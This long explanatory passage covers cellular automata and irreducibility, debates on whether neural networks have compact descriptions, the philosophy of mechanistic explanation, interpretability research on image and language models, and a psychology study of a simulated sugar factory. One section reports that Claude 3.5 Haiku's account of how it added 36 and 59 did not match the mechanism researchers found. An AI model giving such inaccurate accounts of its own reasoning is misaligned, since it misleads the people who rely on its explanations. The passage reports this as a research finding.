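A cellular automaton is a row of cells, each either live (1) or dead (0). At every step all the cells update together, and each cell's new state depends only on its current state and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations of states, so a rule is a list of eight outcomes, and there are 256 such rules. The physicist Stephen Wolfram numbered them by reading the eight outcomes as a binary number. Here are two of the rules.

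| Left neighbour, cell, right neighbour | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New state under rule 90 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| New state under rule 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The two rules differ in two entries out of eight, and one is as easy to learn as the other. If each starts from a single live cell, a computer can work out which cells will be live after 1,024 steps by applying the rule about a million times, once for every cell that could have changed at each step.

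Under rule 90 this is unnecessary. A cell becomes live when exactly one of its neighbours is live, so two live neighbours cancel out. A route from the starting cell goes one place left or right at each step, and a cell is live after t steps if an odd number of t-step routes end on it. To end at distance x (counting right as positive), a route must go right (t + x)/2 times. The number of such routes is the binomial coefficient C(t, (t + x)/2), the number of ways to choose which of the t steps go right. So the cell at distance x is live after t steps exactly when t + x is even and C(t, (t + x)/2) is odd.

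The binomial coefficient C(n, k) is odd exactly when every 1 in the binary form of k is in a place where n also has a 1. In binary, 1,024 is a 1 followed by ten 0s, so C(1,024, k) is odd only when k is 0 or 1,024. After 1,024 steps there are therefore just two live cells, one at distance 1,024 on each side. One step earlier there were 1,024 live cells, because 1,023 is ten 1s in binary and every k from 0 to 1,023 meets the condition. Anyone can use the same method to work out by hand that there will be 128 live cells after a million steps.

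The shortcut also works for other starting rows because Rule 90 is additive, which means that the pattern from several live cells is the combination of the patterns each would produce alone, with overlaps cancelling. After 1,024 steps, a cell is live if and only if exactly one of the two cells 1,024 places to its left and right was live at the start. There is nothing like Simon's rooms here, since every cell depends on its neighbours as much as any other does, yet this strong interaction does not make the pattern hard to predict.

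Nobody knows a comparable shortcut for rule 30. Its first rows are 1, 111, 11001 and 1101111, and the pattern soon looks random. Under this rule, if a cell and its right neighbour are both live, they have the same effect on the cell's next state as either would alone. So we can't work out the effects of the live cells separately and then combine them, as we can for rule 90. That doesn't prove there is no other shortcut. Rule 128, under which a cell is live only if it and both its neighbours were live, isn't additive either, but it is very easy to predict. A cell is live after 1,024 steps exactly when it and the 1,024 cells on each side of it were all live at the start.

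Wolfram calls a system with no shortcut "computationally irreducible". Israeli and Goldenfeld explain in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* that there is no faster way to know the state of such a system after a million steps than to work through all million. Wolfram suggested that such systems are common in nature and that this is why we find complex systems so hard to model.

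It is hard to show that a particular system is irreducible. Wolfram's claim that most of the complicated-looking automata are irreducible is a hypothesis based on numerical experiments. In a longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld point out that the definition of irreducibility is somewhat loose, because it isn't always clear how to compare running times on different kinds of computer. They knew of a proof for only one of the 256 rules, rule 110. No general method can predict the long-run behaviour of rule 110, because the rule can imitate any computer, and such a method would also settle questions that no method can settle.

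The philosopher Mark Bedau used a similar idea to define weak emergence in his 1997 paper "Weak Emergence". A state of the whole is weakly emergent if it follows from the rules for the parts and the starting conditions, but can be derived from them only by simulation. The emergence is "weak" because the parts still determine everything that happens. The two live cells under rule 90 aren't weakly emergent, since a formula gives them. The row under rule 30 would be, if there is no shortcut. But someone who didn't know about binomial coefficients might have thought there was no shortcut for rule 90 either. Calling something weakly emergent usually means guessing that nobody will find a shortcut, and the main evidence is that nobody has found one yet.

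### Asking for less detail

Israeli and Goldenfeld replied to Wolfram that people rarely want to know the state of every cell. A physicist studying a gas wants to know its pressure, not the position of each molecule. Israeli and Goldenfeld therefore looked for coarse descriptions of the 256 automata that would be predictable even when the fine detail was not.

Their method groups the cells into blocks and replaces each block with a single coarse cell. For blocks of three, running the original rule for three steps and then summarising the result must give exactly the same row as summarising first and then running the coarse rule for one step. This must hold for every possible starting row.

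Rule 146, for example, produces a complicated, apparently random pattern. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped its cells into blocks of three and counted a block as live only if all three cells were live. The blocks then follow rule 128, which is easy to predict. Changing a few cells in rule 146's starting row can have effects that spread without limit, but if every block keeps its original label, those changes never affect the coarse description. Someone interested only in the large live regions can therefore predict exactly how they will shrink.

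They also coarsened rule 184, a simple model of traffic in which a live cell is a car that moves one place to the right if that place is empty. If we record only whether each pair of places holds no cars, one or two, a coarse rule tracks the stretches of empty road, flowing traffic and jam. Rule 184 isn't one of the complicated automata, so this doesn't show that irreducibility can be overcome, but it does show the kind of detail a coarse description leaves out, such as which place in a pair holds the car. The explanation of the jam on the ring road leaves out the same kind of detail.

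Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse descriptions for 240 of the 256 rules. The exceptions were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, along with their mirror images and similar variants. Israeli and Goldenfeld's reply therefore doesn't help with rule 30, the case where we most need it. They did not know whether the failures had a deep cause or came from a lack of computing power, but they suspected the latter. They reasoned that the table of outcomes for large blocks, though enormous, must have a lot of structure because it comes entirely from a short rule. In their numerical experiments, tables with more structure were easier to coarsen.

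But a coarse description may be easy to find and give us almost no information. Rule 110, the proven case, never produces the sequence 01010, which can only occur in the starting row. If we label each block of five cells 1 when it holds this sequence and 0 otherwise, every label will be 0 after the first coarse step. This prediction about an irreducible system is correct but, as Israeli and Goldenfeld say, trivial. They got a better result with a 14-state automaton that can also imitate any other. After they filled in the entries that its inventors had left open, a four-state description preserved three kinds of lasting structure and omitted everything else.

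So a system can be unpredictable for one question and predictable for another. The system determines which coarse descriptions are valid, and we choose among them according to what we want to know. I think this answers the more sweeping claims about irreducibility, though the description we want may not be valid.

The lack of a shortcut causes little trouble when the question is how a trained network will handle a single input. An image classifier does a fixed amount of arithmetic, and anyone can run it. Questions about all inputs are harder, such as whether any photograph would make the classifier mistake a fish for a dog. Jakovac, Berényi and Posfay (2020), in *Understanding understanding*, put the number of possible one-megapixel colour images at about 10 to the power of 7,224,720. Nobody can run the network on all of them, so answering such questions would require a general description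 of what the network does. Israeli and Goldenfeld limit their optimism to systems whose complexity comes from very simple rules. A network's arithmetic is simple, but it uses millions or billions of different weights, and there may be no short rule behind them.

### When the description is too long

In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) argue that there is often no compact account of how a neural network works. They start with the game of noughts and crosses, which has 255,168 possible games, yet three rules are enough to make a player unbeatable. These rules are a complete and compact account of good play.

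Go has no known short list of rules that makes a player unbeatable, although players have written instructional books for a very long time. Lillicrap and Kording think this is because the useful rules have a long tail, so that after any small number of them, the rest still hold a lot of information about how to play better. They estimate that there are about 10¹⁶⁰⁰ reasonably probable games, if a game has 800 moves with 100 options each. Knowledge that rules out half of these still leaves 5 × 10¹⁵⁹⁹. A network that plays Go well has to reflect this complexity, and simplified versions tend to play worse.

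Go is a slightly awkward example, though, because perfect play does have a short description. The rules are short, and so is the instruction to examine every possible line of play and pick the best. But no computer could ever finish that search, and, as with rule 30, we have no shortcut. A telephone directory is the opposite case. Looking up a number takes a few seconds, but nobody can replace the directory with a formula, because the numbers follow from nothing simpler.

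Lillicrap and Kording's other example, balloons, is much more like the directory. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that a famous song is about red ones. None of this follows from a general principle, and people have similar knowledge about perhaps 30,000 kinds of object. A network that recognises objects as well as people do must store a great many such facts in its weights. It learned them from the world, and if these aspects of the world can't be described briefly, an accurate account of the network can't be brief either.

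Lillicrap and Kording support this with evidence from attempts to shrink networks. In 2019 researchers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, to fewer than about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and the compressed versions were no easier for people to understand than the originals. Even for networks that recognise handwritten digits, a much easier task, no one had a readily understandable version. However, Lillicrap and Kording expect good models of the reflex that steadies the eyes when the head turns, because the part of the world it deals with is simple.

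Many neuroscientists hope for a description of the brain that is much shorter than a list of its cells but still accurate. They often point to physics, where temperature, pressure and a few other quantities are enough to predict what a gas will do, even though nobody can state the position and speed of every molecule. Lillicrap and Kording reject the comparison. The atoms in their gas are all alike, and after a few collisions an atom's past makes no difference. A brain cell may be unlike every other, and its connections may reflect events as far back as the animal's birth. Swapping two atoms therefore changes nothing, but swapping two brain cells might, so the gas passes Wimsatt's first test and the brain probably fails it.

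This is a good reason not to expect a few averages to describe a brain or a trained network. It is a weaker reason to give up on short descriptions, because they can exist and be very hard to spot. Jakovac and colleagues give the example of 001, 010, 100 and 111, which are all the three-digit binary sequences with an odd number of 1s. Each digit is 1 in exactly half of the sequences, and any two digits seem unrelated, so someone who studied the digits only singly and in pairs would conclude that the set was random. People who have failed to find a compact account of a network may have missed one in the same way, or no such account may exist. Lillicrap and Kording suggest that researchers might try to prove that none exists, but they leave open the possibility that someone will find one.

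A more practical objection is that Lillicrap and Kording set a very high standard for understanding. The compact account they have in mind would let an engineer write a powerful network directly, without training it, and few people need that. Someone who wants to use an image classifier on an underwater camera may only need to know whether it identifies fish by the fingers of the people holding them. The answer fits in one sentence, and would be just as useful if the rest of the network had no short description. Lillicrap and Kording accept that simplified descriptions can be interesting and can help with practical predictions, such as where a person's eyes will move. They deny only that such a description could perform the whole of a complicated task.

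Which details are worth keeping depends on the question, as it did with the automata. Jakovac and colleagues illustrate this with a Renoir painting of a woman with a cat. We can describe it as pixels, as brush strokes, or as a woman, a cat and a yellow blouse, and for a single picture none of these is better than the others. Once we want to know what a collection of pictures has in common, some descriptions become much better. In a collection of cat pictures, "contains a cat" is true of every picture, while the colour of the top left pixel varies. They define understanding a collection as finding a description that separates what is fixed from what varies freely. Such a description need not be short, because the instructions for turning pixels into "contains a cat" may be as long as the network itself.

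### Understanding the training instead

Lillicrap and Kording's main proposal is that if the trained network is too complicated to understand, perhaps we should try to understand how it came about. A programmer can define a network that learns to recognise objects in fewer than 100 lines of code. The code specifies the architecture (how the units are arranged), the objective (what counts as an error) and the learning rule (how errors change the weights). Students learn these things in an ordinary course, and engineers who know them can build variants for other tasks. Lillicrap and Kording advise neuroscientists to ask how the brain learns to work before they ask how it works. They note that an animal's genes can hold only a limited amount of information, so the rules that set up its brain may be compact even if the adult brain is not.

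Simon had made a similar distinction. We can define a circle as all the points at the same distance from a centre, or we can say how to draw one with a pair of compasses. He compared descriptions of the result to blueprints and descriptions of the process to recipes. A file of weights describes the result of training, and the training code, which is much shorter, describes the process.

But it is short partly because it leaves out the training data, which matters most. A developer needs this data, perhaps millions of photographs, as well as the code to produce the network. Lillicrap and Kording acknowledge that nobody can communicate the data in any straightforward way. Someone could look at every picture and still not grasp what a network would learn from the whole collection. So the complexity remains, but it is now in the data, where it may be easier to examine.

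The recipe also doesn't determine which network training will produce. Jakovac and colleagues note that networks end up with different weights if they start from different random values or get their examples in a different order, though they do the task about equally well. Even networks with identical training scores can follow different rules, and so behave differently on new inputs. With the anglers' photographs, the same code and pictures could produce a network that detects fish or one that detects fingers. A developer who knew the recipe perfectly could suspect this problem and might add photographs of fish without hands, but would still have to test a particular network or look inside it to find out what it had learned.

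Knowing the recipe is still the best guide to what to change when a network goes wrong, and to what another network trained in the same way would probably be like. But it doesn't help much in predicting the unusual behaviour of a particular network, and most people who depend on a network depend on a particular one.

### What has changed since 2019

Lillicrap and Kording wrote that nobody could say how a trained network classifies an image or chooses a move, except by pointing to its weights and the operations it performs. That is now too strong, since researchers have traced circuits for a number of specific tasks, including addition in the small network that uses waves. The claim is still roughly true of large networks as a whole, judging by the 2025 review by Sharkey and colleagues.

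Lillicrap and Kording also thought that an architecture and a set of weights would be of little use beyond the exact task the network already did, which has turned out to be wrong for language models. Several companies publish their models' weights, and other developers routinely adapt them to new tasks with a little more training.

Training methods have also changed. In 2019, a few pages of code and a public collection of photographs could explain how a leading image classifier was produced. Developers now usually train a large language model in several stages, with different data and objectives, and companies often keep much of the data and many of the details private. An outsider trying to understand such a model through its training may therefore have less information than one who has downloaded its weights.

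## What does a mechanistic explanation add to a list of parts?

Someone who downloads a model's weights gets a complete list of its parts and connections, but no explanation of what the model does. Similarly, electron microscopes showed biologists the folded inner membrane of the mitochondrion, the part of a cell that supplies most of its usable energy, several years before anyone knew what the folds were for. Since the 1990s, a group of philosophers known as the new mechanists have studied how biologists get from a list of parts to an explanation. They argue that biologists also have to find out what each part does and how the parts are organised, and then show that this organisation would produce the behaviour. Some researchers now take the same steps with neural networks.

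### Activities and organisation

For much of the twentieth century, most philosophers of science thought that explaining an event meant deducing it from a law. Bechtel and Abrahamsen (2005), in *Explanation*, show why this account fits biology poorly. In the last stage of extracting energy from food, cells store the energy in ATP, making at most three molecules for each atom of oxygen they use. This rule is reliable but only describes what happens. The explanation for the limit is that the main ATP-making step occurs three times in the chain of reactions that ends in water.

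*Thinking About Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes". Entities are the parts, and activities are what they do, such as pushing, bending or bonding. One of its examples is the sudden rise in voltage in a nerve cell. At rest, the inside of the cell is about 70 millivolts below the outside. The cell's membrane contains channel proteins, each with a corkscrew-shaped section that carries positive charges. A rise in voltage nearby repels these charges, which turns the corkscrew and opens a pore. Another section of the protein bends into the pore, and its charges let sodium through but not other ions. Sodium flows in until the inside is about 50 millivolts above the outside.

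A list of parts includes the protein, its charges and the sodium. The explanation adds that the charges repel, the corkscrew turns, the pore opens and the sodium flows, in that order and in those places. In a diagram where A leads to B and B leads to C, each arrow should stand for an activity that someone can name. If an arrow doesn't, the account has a gap, and Machamer and colleagues call an account with such a gap a sketch.

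In 1953, for example, the biochemist Paul Zamecnik drew a diagram of how cells make proteins. It showed where the energy came from and where in the cell the work took place, but not how amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, were put in the right order. A year later James Watson filled this gap by proposing that the molecule RNA had holes of different shapes, and that each amino acid fell into the hole it fitted. His proposal was plausible but wrong. The RNA at the site where cells make proteins turned out to be very similar from species to species, so its holes could hardly have produced such different proteins. An explanation can therefore have no gaps and still be false, which is why biologists test the steps by experiment.

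### From taking apart to putting together

The new mechanists describe mechanistic explanation as a series of tasks, although in practice biologists go back and forth between them. The first task is to specify the phenomenon, including the conditions under which it occurs. Yeast, for instance, ferments only when it has glucose and a molecule called ADP but no oxygen, so an account of fermentation has to cover those conditions.

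They then decompose the system, either into physical parts or into the operations that together produce the behaviour. The useful pieces are the working parts, which perform operations. Bechtel and Abrahamsen cite Craver's point that one could dice any system into cubes, but the cubes wouldn't individually do anything that helps to explain its behaviour.

The next task, localisation, is to assign each operation to a part. A successful match is evidence that both the part and the operation are real. Many biologists once suspected that the Golgi apparatus, a structure in cells, was a product of the stains they used to see it. In 1949 Albert Claude and George Palade made similar-looking structures out of materials much like the stains, which seemed to support the suspicion. Palade later showed that newly made proteins travel to the Golgi area, where the cell packs them for release. Serious investigators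 stopped doubting that the apparatus existed once they knew what it did.

The last task is recomposition, showing that the parts, working together, produce the phenomenon. A diagram of the heart shows its chambers and valves, but someone has to imagine the blood moving through them. Bechtel and Abrahamsen cite experiments in which people worked out how a set of pulleys would move by following them one at a time, even though all the pulleys move at once. This is manageable with a few pulleys, but people lose track of the interactions in a complicated system, so scientists build a scale model or run a simulation.

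All of this assumes that a system has parts that researchers can usefully study separately. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science*, the mechanistic approach comes partly from Simon's idea of nearly decomposable systems, and systems without that structure are a problem for it. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, argues that the new mechanists haven't specified the right parts or level of detail clearly enough to separate good explanations from bad ones. Biologists can often manage without such a rule because they have decades of practice in recognising organs, cells and molecules, which neural network researchers lack.

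### Finding the working parts of a network

The obvious parts of a neural network are its units, but distributed representation makes them poor working parts. Suppose a network uses two units, whose values can be positive or negative, to represent what is in a picture. A cat raises both units by 1. A car raises the first by 1 and lowers the second by 1.

| Picture | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Half the sum | Half the difference |
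|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cat | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Car | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cat and car | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Neither unit alone detects cats. The first responds to both cats and cars, and the second is at 0 both when the picture shows a cat and a car and when it shows neither. Someone who switched off the first unit would damage the coding of both cats and cars, and might conclude that the unit detected only one of them, depending on which pictures they tried. But half the sum of the two units is 1 exactly when there is a cat, and half the difference is 1 exactly when there is a car, so these two combinations are the features. They are easy to find here because there are as many units as features. Large networks seem to have many more features than units, so the combinations overlap and researchers can't separate them as cleanly.

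In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) argue that the new mechanists' methods can still work, provided researchers look for the working parts instead of assuming they are the units or layers the developers specified. Their main example is *Curve Circuits* (2021), in which Cammarata, Goh and colleagues wanted to explain how some units in InceptionV1, a network that classifies images, detect curves.

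For each unit in the first five layers, the team first generated an image that activated it strongly, and they sorted the units into families by what these images showed. They then followed the connections backwards from the curve detectors. Early units detect small striped patches, later ones combine these into lines and slight curves, and the curve detectors combine those. To rule out that the curve detectors were responding to particular curved objects rather than to curves, the team tested them on photographs and on artificial curves with different colours and fills. Finally, a team member rebuilt the circuit by setting the weights of an empty network by hand, following the explanation. The new network's curve detectors responded to test images much as the originals did.

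The hand-built version is better evidence than the pictures alone, because a mistaken account of the connections would probably have produced a network that behaved differently. The circuit also shows that an explanation can be much shorter than a list, since a few sentences describe what its roughly 50,000 weights do. However, the whole network has between five and six million weights, so the circuit is only about 1 per cent of it, and curves are one of the easier things to recognise in a picture. In reply to doubts about whether networks have separable parts, Kästner and Crook say that separability is a matter of degree and that researchers will find out only by trying.

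Rabiza (2024) adds an example from language models in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (explainable AI). In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a layer of 512 units in a small model. They trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild the layer's activations from a much larger set of patterns, using only a few at a time. This gave them more than 4,000 of these patterns, called features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. A person who examined features and units without knowing which was which found the features much easier to interpret.

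The researchers could also choose how many features the second network would find. Choosing a small number gave coarse features, and choosing a larger number split them into finer ones. So there may be no fact about how many parts this layer has, which is close to Franklin-Hall's complaint. This needn't matter much if the coarse and fine descriptions agree about what the network does, just as a map of countries can agree with a map of counties.

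Rabiza also considers whether a network is a mechanism at all, since it is a set of calculations that many kinds of hardware could carry out. He answers that an explanation can leave out the hardware and still be useful. Similarly, Machamer and colleagues point out that neurobiologists rarely go below the level of molecules, because their explanations don't need that detail.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

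Language models can add numbers, though nobody programs them to. Most people learn at school to add 36 and 59 by adding 6 and 9 to get 15, writing down the 5, carrying the 1, and adding 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. A language model might have learned this method from text, or it might have memorised the answers. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, and found a different method.

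Researchers first had to find parts they could interpret. Each layer of Haiku contains an attention step, which moves information between positions in the text, and a block of units (a multilayer perceptron), which processes the information at each position. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how to train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate these blocks. The transcoder uses features in place of the original units, and its training favours having few of them active at once. Each feature takes its input from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones. Replacing the blocks with the transcoder produces the replacement model. For Haiku, the transcoder had about 30 million features.

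The imitation is far from perfect. For a smaller, 18-layer research model, the best replacement model matched the original's most likely next piece of text only about half the time. The researchers therefore built a corrected version for each prompt they studied, a type that Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* calls a local replacement model. They measured the transcoder's error at every point and added it back, and they kept the attention patterns from the original run. The corrected version gives exactly the same output as Haiku on that prompt. This doesn't show that the features are right, since the corrections would cancel any error, but it lets researchers see how much the features contribute to the output and how much the corrections do.

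They then drew an attribution graph. Its nodes are the pieces of the prompt, the active features, the corrections and the possible outputs. An arrow shows how much one node directly contributes to another. Because the attention patterns are fixed, this is a simple product:

contribution of feature s to feature t = (activation of s) × (weight from s to t)

If two features with activations of 2 and 1 feed a third through weights of 0.5 and −0.3, they contribute 1 and −0.3, so the third receives 0.7 from them. A full graph has far too many nodes to read, so the researchers removed those with little effect on the answer, then grouped similar features by hand and named each group.

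To work out what the arithmetic features meant, researchers ran Haiku on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted when each feature was active. A feature for "the first number is about 36" makes a band parallel to one side of the plot. A feature for "the total is about 92" makes a diagonal band, because one number must fall as the other rises to keep the total the same. A feature for "one number ends in 6 and the other in 9" makes a regular grid of dots.

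When Haiku adds 36 and 59, the graph shows two main parallel paths. On one path, features for the approximate size of the two numbers feed features for a total of about 92. On the other, features for a last digit of 6 and a last digit of 9 feed a feature that works like an entry in an addition table, which feeds features for a total ending in 5. The two paths combine near the end, and Haiku answers 95.

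Neither path could produce the answer alone. Many numbers end in 5 and many are close to 92, but 95 is the only number ending in 5 that is less than 5 away from 92. In general, if the last digit is right and the estimate is off by less than 5, the two together determine the total. Haiku doesn't need to carry the 1, because the estimate already reflects it. A list of the same features, without the arrows that show how they are organised, would not show why Haiku gets the sum right.

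The researchers tested the graph by suppressing groups of features in Haiku itself and checking whether later features and the answer changed as the graph implied. In one test they suppressed the feature for 6 plus 9 and activated the one for 9 plus 9, which ought to give a total ending in 8, and the output changed accordingly. They also found the 6-plus-9 feature active in text that contains no sum. For example, Haiku had to predict the year of a reference to volume 36 of a journal whose first volume came out in 1960. The right answer is 1959 plus 36, or 1995, and the same feature helped to produce the final 5. This would be hard to explain if Haiku had only memorised a list of sums.

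When the researchers asked Haiku how it had got 95, it described a different method, saying it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. Lindsey and colleagues think Haiku learned to explain addition from text in which people explain it, but learned to add through training that rewarded correct predictions, whatever the method. The graph may have missed something, so it can't completely rule out a carrying step. But the interventions support the two paths, and only Haiku's own answer supports the school method. Anyone who relied on that answer would have had a clear, complete and probably false explanation, like Watson's holes.

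The addition example is one of the successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the prompts and decided what counted as satisfying, so the figure might be lower for a random sample of what people ask Haiku. Even a successful graph shows only part of what the model does on a single prompt. According to *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's summary of the work, it takes a person a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of a few dozen words. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that researchers from Anthropic and four other organisations have since replicated and extended the method on other models, so it doesn't depend on access to Haiku.

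### Simpler networks and higher-level descriptions

One response to these difficulties is to train networks that are easier to explain. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models with nearly all weights fixed at zero, so each unit had only a few connections (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). They then gave the models simple tasks and, for each one, removed every part the task didn't need.

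One task was to close quoted text in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that had opened it. The circuit for this is small enough to describe in full. At the opening mark, one unit detects that there is a quotation mark, and another distinguishes single from double. At the end of the text, an attention step uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal, and the model outputs the matching mark. The circuit still does the task when the researchers remove the rest of the model, but it fails when they remove a few of the circuit's connections.

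On average, the circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. The units in these models often make good working parts, so researchers don't need a replacement model that could introduce errors. But Gao and colleagues estimate that these models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary ones of similar ability. They also had trouble keeping the circuits understandable beyond some tens of millions of non-zero weights, whereas commercial models have billions. Explaining a specially trained model also doesn't explain the model people actually use, though the team has early results on linking the two.

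Other researchers look for descriptions at a higher level than single features. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues published work on verbalizable representations, which are those a model can put into words. It would help to know which representations these are, because in the addition example Haiku's account of its method did not match the features that produced the answer.

### Can more than one circuit be right?

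In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network's behaviour has only one mechanistic explanation. They studied networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation, and they usually found several. Different circuits in the same network could reproduce its behaviour, and a single circuit could have more than one interpretation.

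A made-up network shows how this can happen. It takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer yes when exactly one of them is 1. It has four units:

a = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

b = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

c = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

d = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

The network's output is half of a + b plus half of c − 2d, and it answers yes if the output is above a quarter. For all four possible inputs, the output is correctly 1 or 0. If we delete either c and d or a and b, the output is a half or 0, so the answers are still right. The network therefore contains two circuits that share no units, and each does the whole task. The circuit made of a and b checks whether one input is larger than the other, while the one made of c and d adds the inputs and cancels the total if both are 1.

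The circuits agree on every input the network was designed for, but not on others. If both inputs are 0.5, the first gives no and the second gives yes. If the inputs are 2 and 0, the first gives yes and the second gives no. The complete network answers yes both times, so each circuit is a wrong guide to it in one of the two cases. (Whether real explanations help with unfamiliar inputs is a separate, empirical question.)

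Bechtel and Abrahamsen would not be surprised by this, since different mechanisms can lead to the same prediction, just as different laws can. They recommend testing individual components as well as the behaviour of the whole. This works in the made-up network, because anyone who recorded all four units would see that both circuits were active and that the right explanation includes both. But testing components doesn't always identify a single explanation. Méloux and colleagues also tried starting with a candidate algorithm and intervening to check whether the network's internal states matched the algorithm's steps, and several different algorithms passed.

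Méloux and colleagues suggest that predicting and controlling a network may not require a unique explanation. That seems reasonable for an engineer who wants to repair a fault and can check whether the repair worked. It is less satisfactory for someone who wants to know how the network actually reached an answer, and Méloux and colleagues accept that such a person may need stricter criteria.

### The difficulty of the search

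Even if there is a best circuit, finding it may take too long. A network with 40 units has about a trillion possible sets of units, and each extra unit doubles the number. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) proved that for many versions of the problem, such as finding the smallest circuit that reproduces a network's behaviour, no method can be fast on every network, even one that avoids checking every set. The proofs assume a conjecture that most computer scientists believe is true. In many cases, settling for an approximate answer doesn't help.

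These worst-case results show that some networks would defeat any fast method, but not that trained networks are among them. Kästner and Crook expect large networks to contain many repeated patterns, such as families of curve detectors that differ only in their angle, which would make the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues also found that some less ambitious questions can be answered quickly. For example, a fast method can find a circuit that does the task and contains at least one unit it can't do without, though the circuit may include many units it doesn't need. The results are therefore a good reason to doubt any claim that a method reliably finds the smallest circuit, but not to doubt the circuits that researchers have found and tested.

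### When interventions mislead

Interventions can also lead researchers to assign a function to the wrong part, as when Jonas and Kording found transistors that seemed dedicated to *Donkey Kong*. Neural networks allow more precise interventions than switching a part off, but these have problems too. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) examines a common test in which researchers copy the value of a suspected feature from one run into another. If the output changes to match, they conclude that the network uses the feature.

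Suppose one unit in a network is at 1 for a cat and −1 for a dog, but nothing later in the network uses it. A second unit could change the network's answer, but it stays at 0 for both animals. The sum of the two units is 1 for a cat and −1 for a dog, so a researcher mistakes it for the network's animal feature. To test this, she tries to change the answer for a dog to "cat" by raising the sum by 2, and the natural way is to add 1 to each unit. The answer does change, but only because she moved the second unit from 0 to 1. The test therefore seems to confirm the feature, even though it worked by activating a unit that plays no part in telling cats from dogs.

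Makelov and colleagues found cases of this kind in real language models. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) replied that the criteria for calling a result an illusion are too broad and would also rule out explanations that most researchers would accept. Either way, a researcher can check a particular case by changing the two units separately. In the example, changing the unit that distinguishes the animals would have no effect, and only the unit that responds to both animals in the same way would affect the result.

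A replacement model can also match the original model's behaviour while leaving out intermediate steps. *Cross Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a post on the forum LessWrong, shows this in a small artificial model whose true circuit was known. The model reached its answer in several steps, but the transcoder represented them as a set of single steps from input to output. It could do this because its features can contribute directly to later layers, and because its training favours having few active features. The post has only preliminary evidence from real language models, where transcoders confined to one layer sometimes suggest a very different circuit for the same behaviour.

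In the addition example, there is good evidence that Haiku handles the last digit partly separately from the approximate size, because the researchers changed features in Haiku itself and saw the answer change. The graph is weaker evidence of how many steps each path takes, because a transcoder could have merged several steps into one.

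## How well can experience predict a system without explaining it?

A team of researchers needed a second network with about 30 million features to work out how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers. Most people who rely on a language model will never attempt this kind of analysis and instead learn what to expect by using the model, much as the commuter learned when her road clogs. Psychologists have studied this kind of learning by asking people to run simulated systems, and one of the best known is a sugar factory.

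### The sugar factory

Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, compared how well people could control a simulated system with how well they could answer questions about it. In the sugar factory, the manager chose how many workers to employ on each turn, and the computer then showed how much sugar the factory had made. The aim was to reach a target of 9,000 tons and stay there. Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995), in *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge*, give the rule that determined the output, which the managers did not see:

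new output = 2 × workers − previous output

The workforce was measured in hundreds of workers and output in thousands of tons, and both values stayed between 1 and 12. On about two thirds of turns, the program randomly raised or lowered output by 1,000 tons, so anything from 8,000 to 10,000 tons counted as a hit.

Suppose the last output was 6,000 tons and the manager employs 900 workers. Leaving out the random part, the new output is 18 − 6 = 12, or 12,000 tons. If she keeps the same 900 workers, the next output is 18 − 12 = 6, and output will alternate between 6,000 and 12,000 tons until she changes the workforce. To hit the target of 9,000 tons, she should set the workforce (in hundreds) halfway between the last output and the target (both in thousands of tons). After 5,000 tons, for example, 700 workers give 14 − 5 = 9. The rule is simple when written out but hard to discover from the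 display, especially for someone who expects the same workforce to produce the same amount of sugar every time.

With practice, people got better at controlling the system but no better at answering written questions about it, such as what the output would be after a given change in the workforce. When the researchers explained the system in words, people answered more questions correctly, but they controlled it better only if they also talked aloud while they worked. Talking aloud without the explanation made no difference. The review *Implicit learning* (Dienes and Berry, 1997) reports that many people could not say how they had controlled the factory and protested that they were unable to put it into words.

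Berry and Broadbent also found that people who controlled the system well tended to answer fewer questions correctly. Some researchers concluded that people have a conscious and an unconscious way of learning, which interfere with each other, but later experiments suggest a less dramatic explanation.

### What the managers had learned

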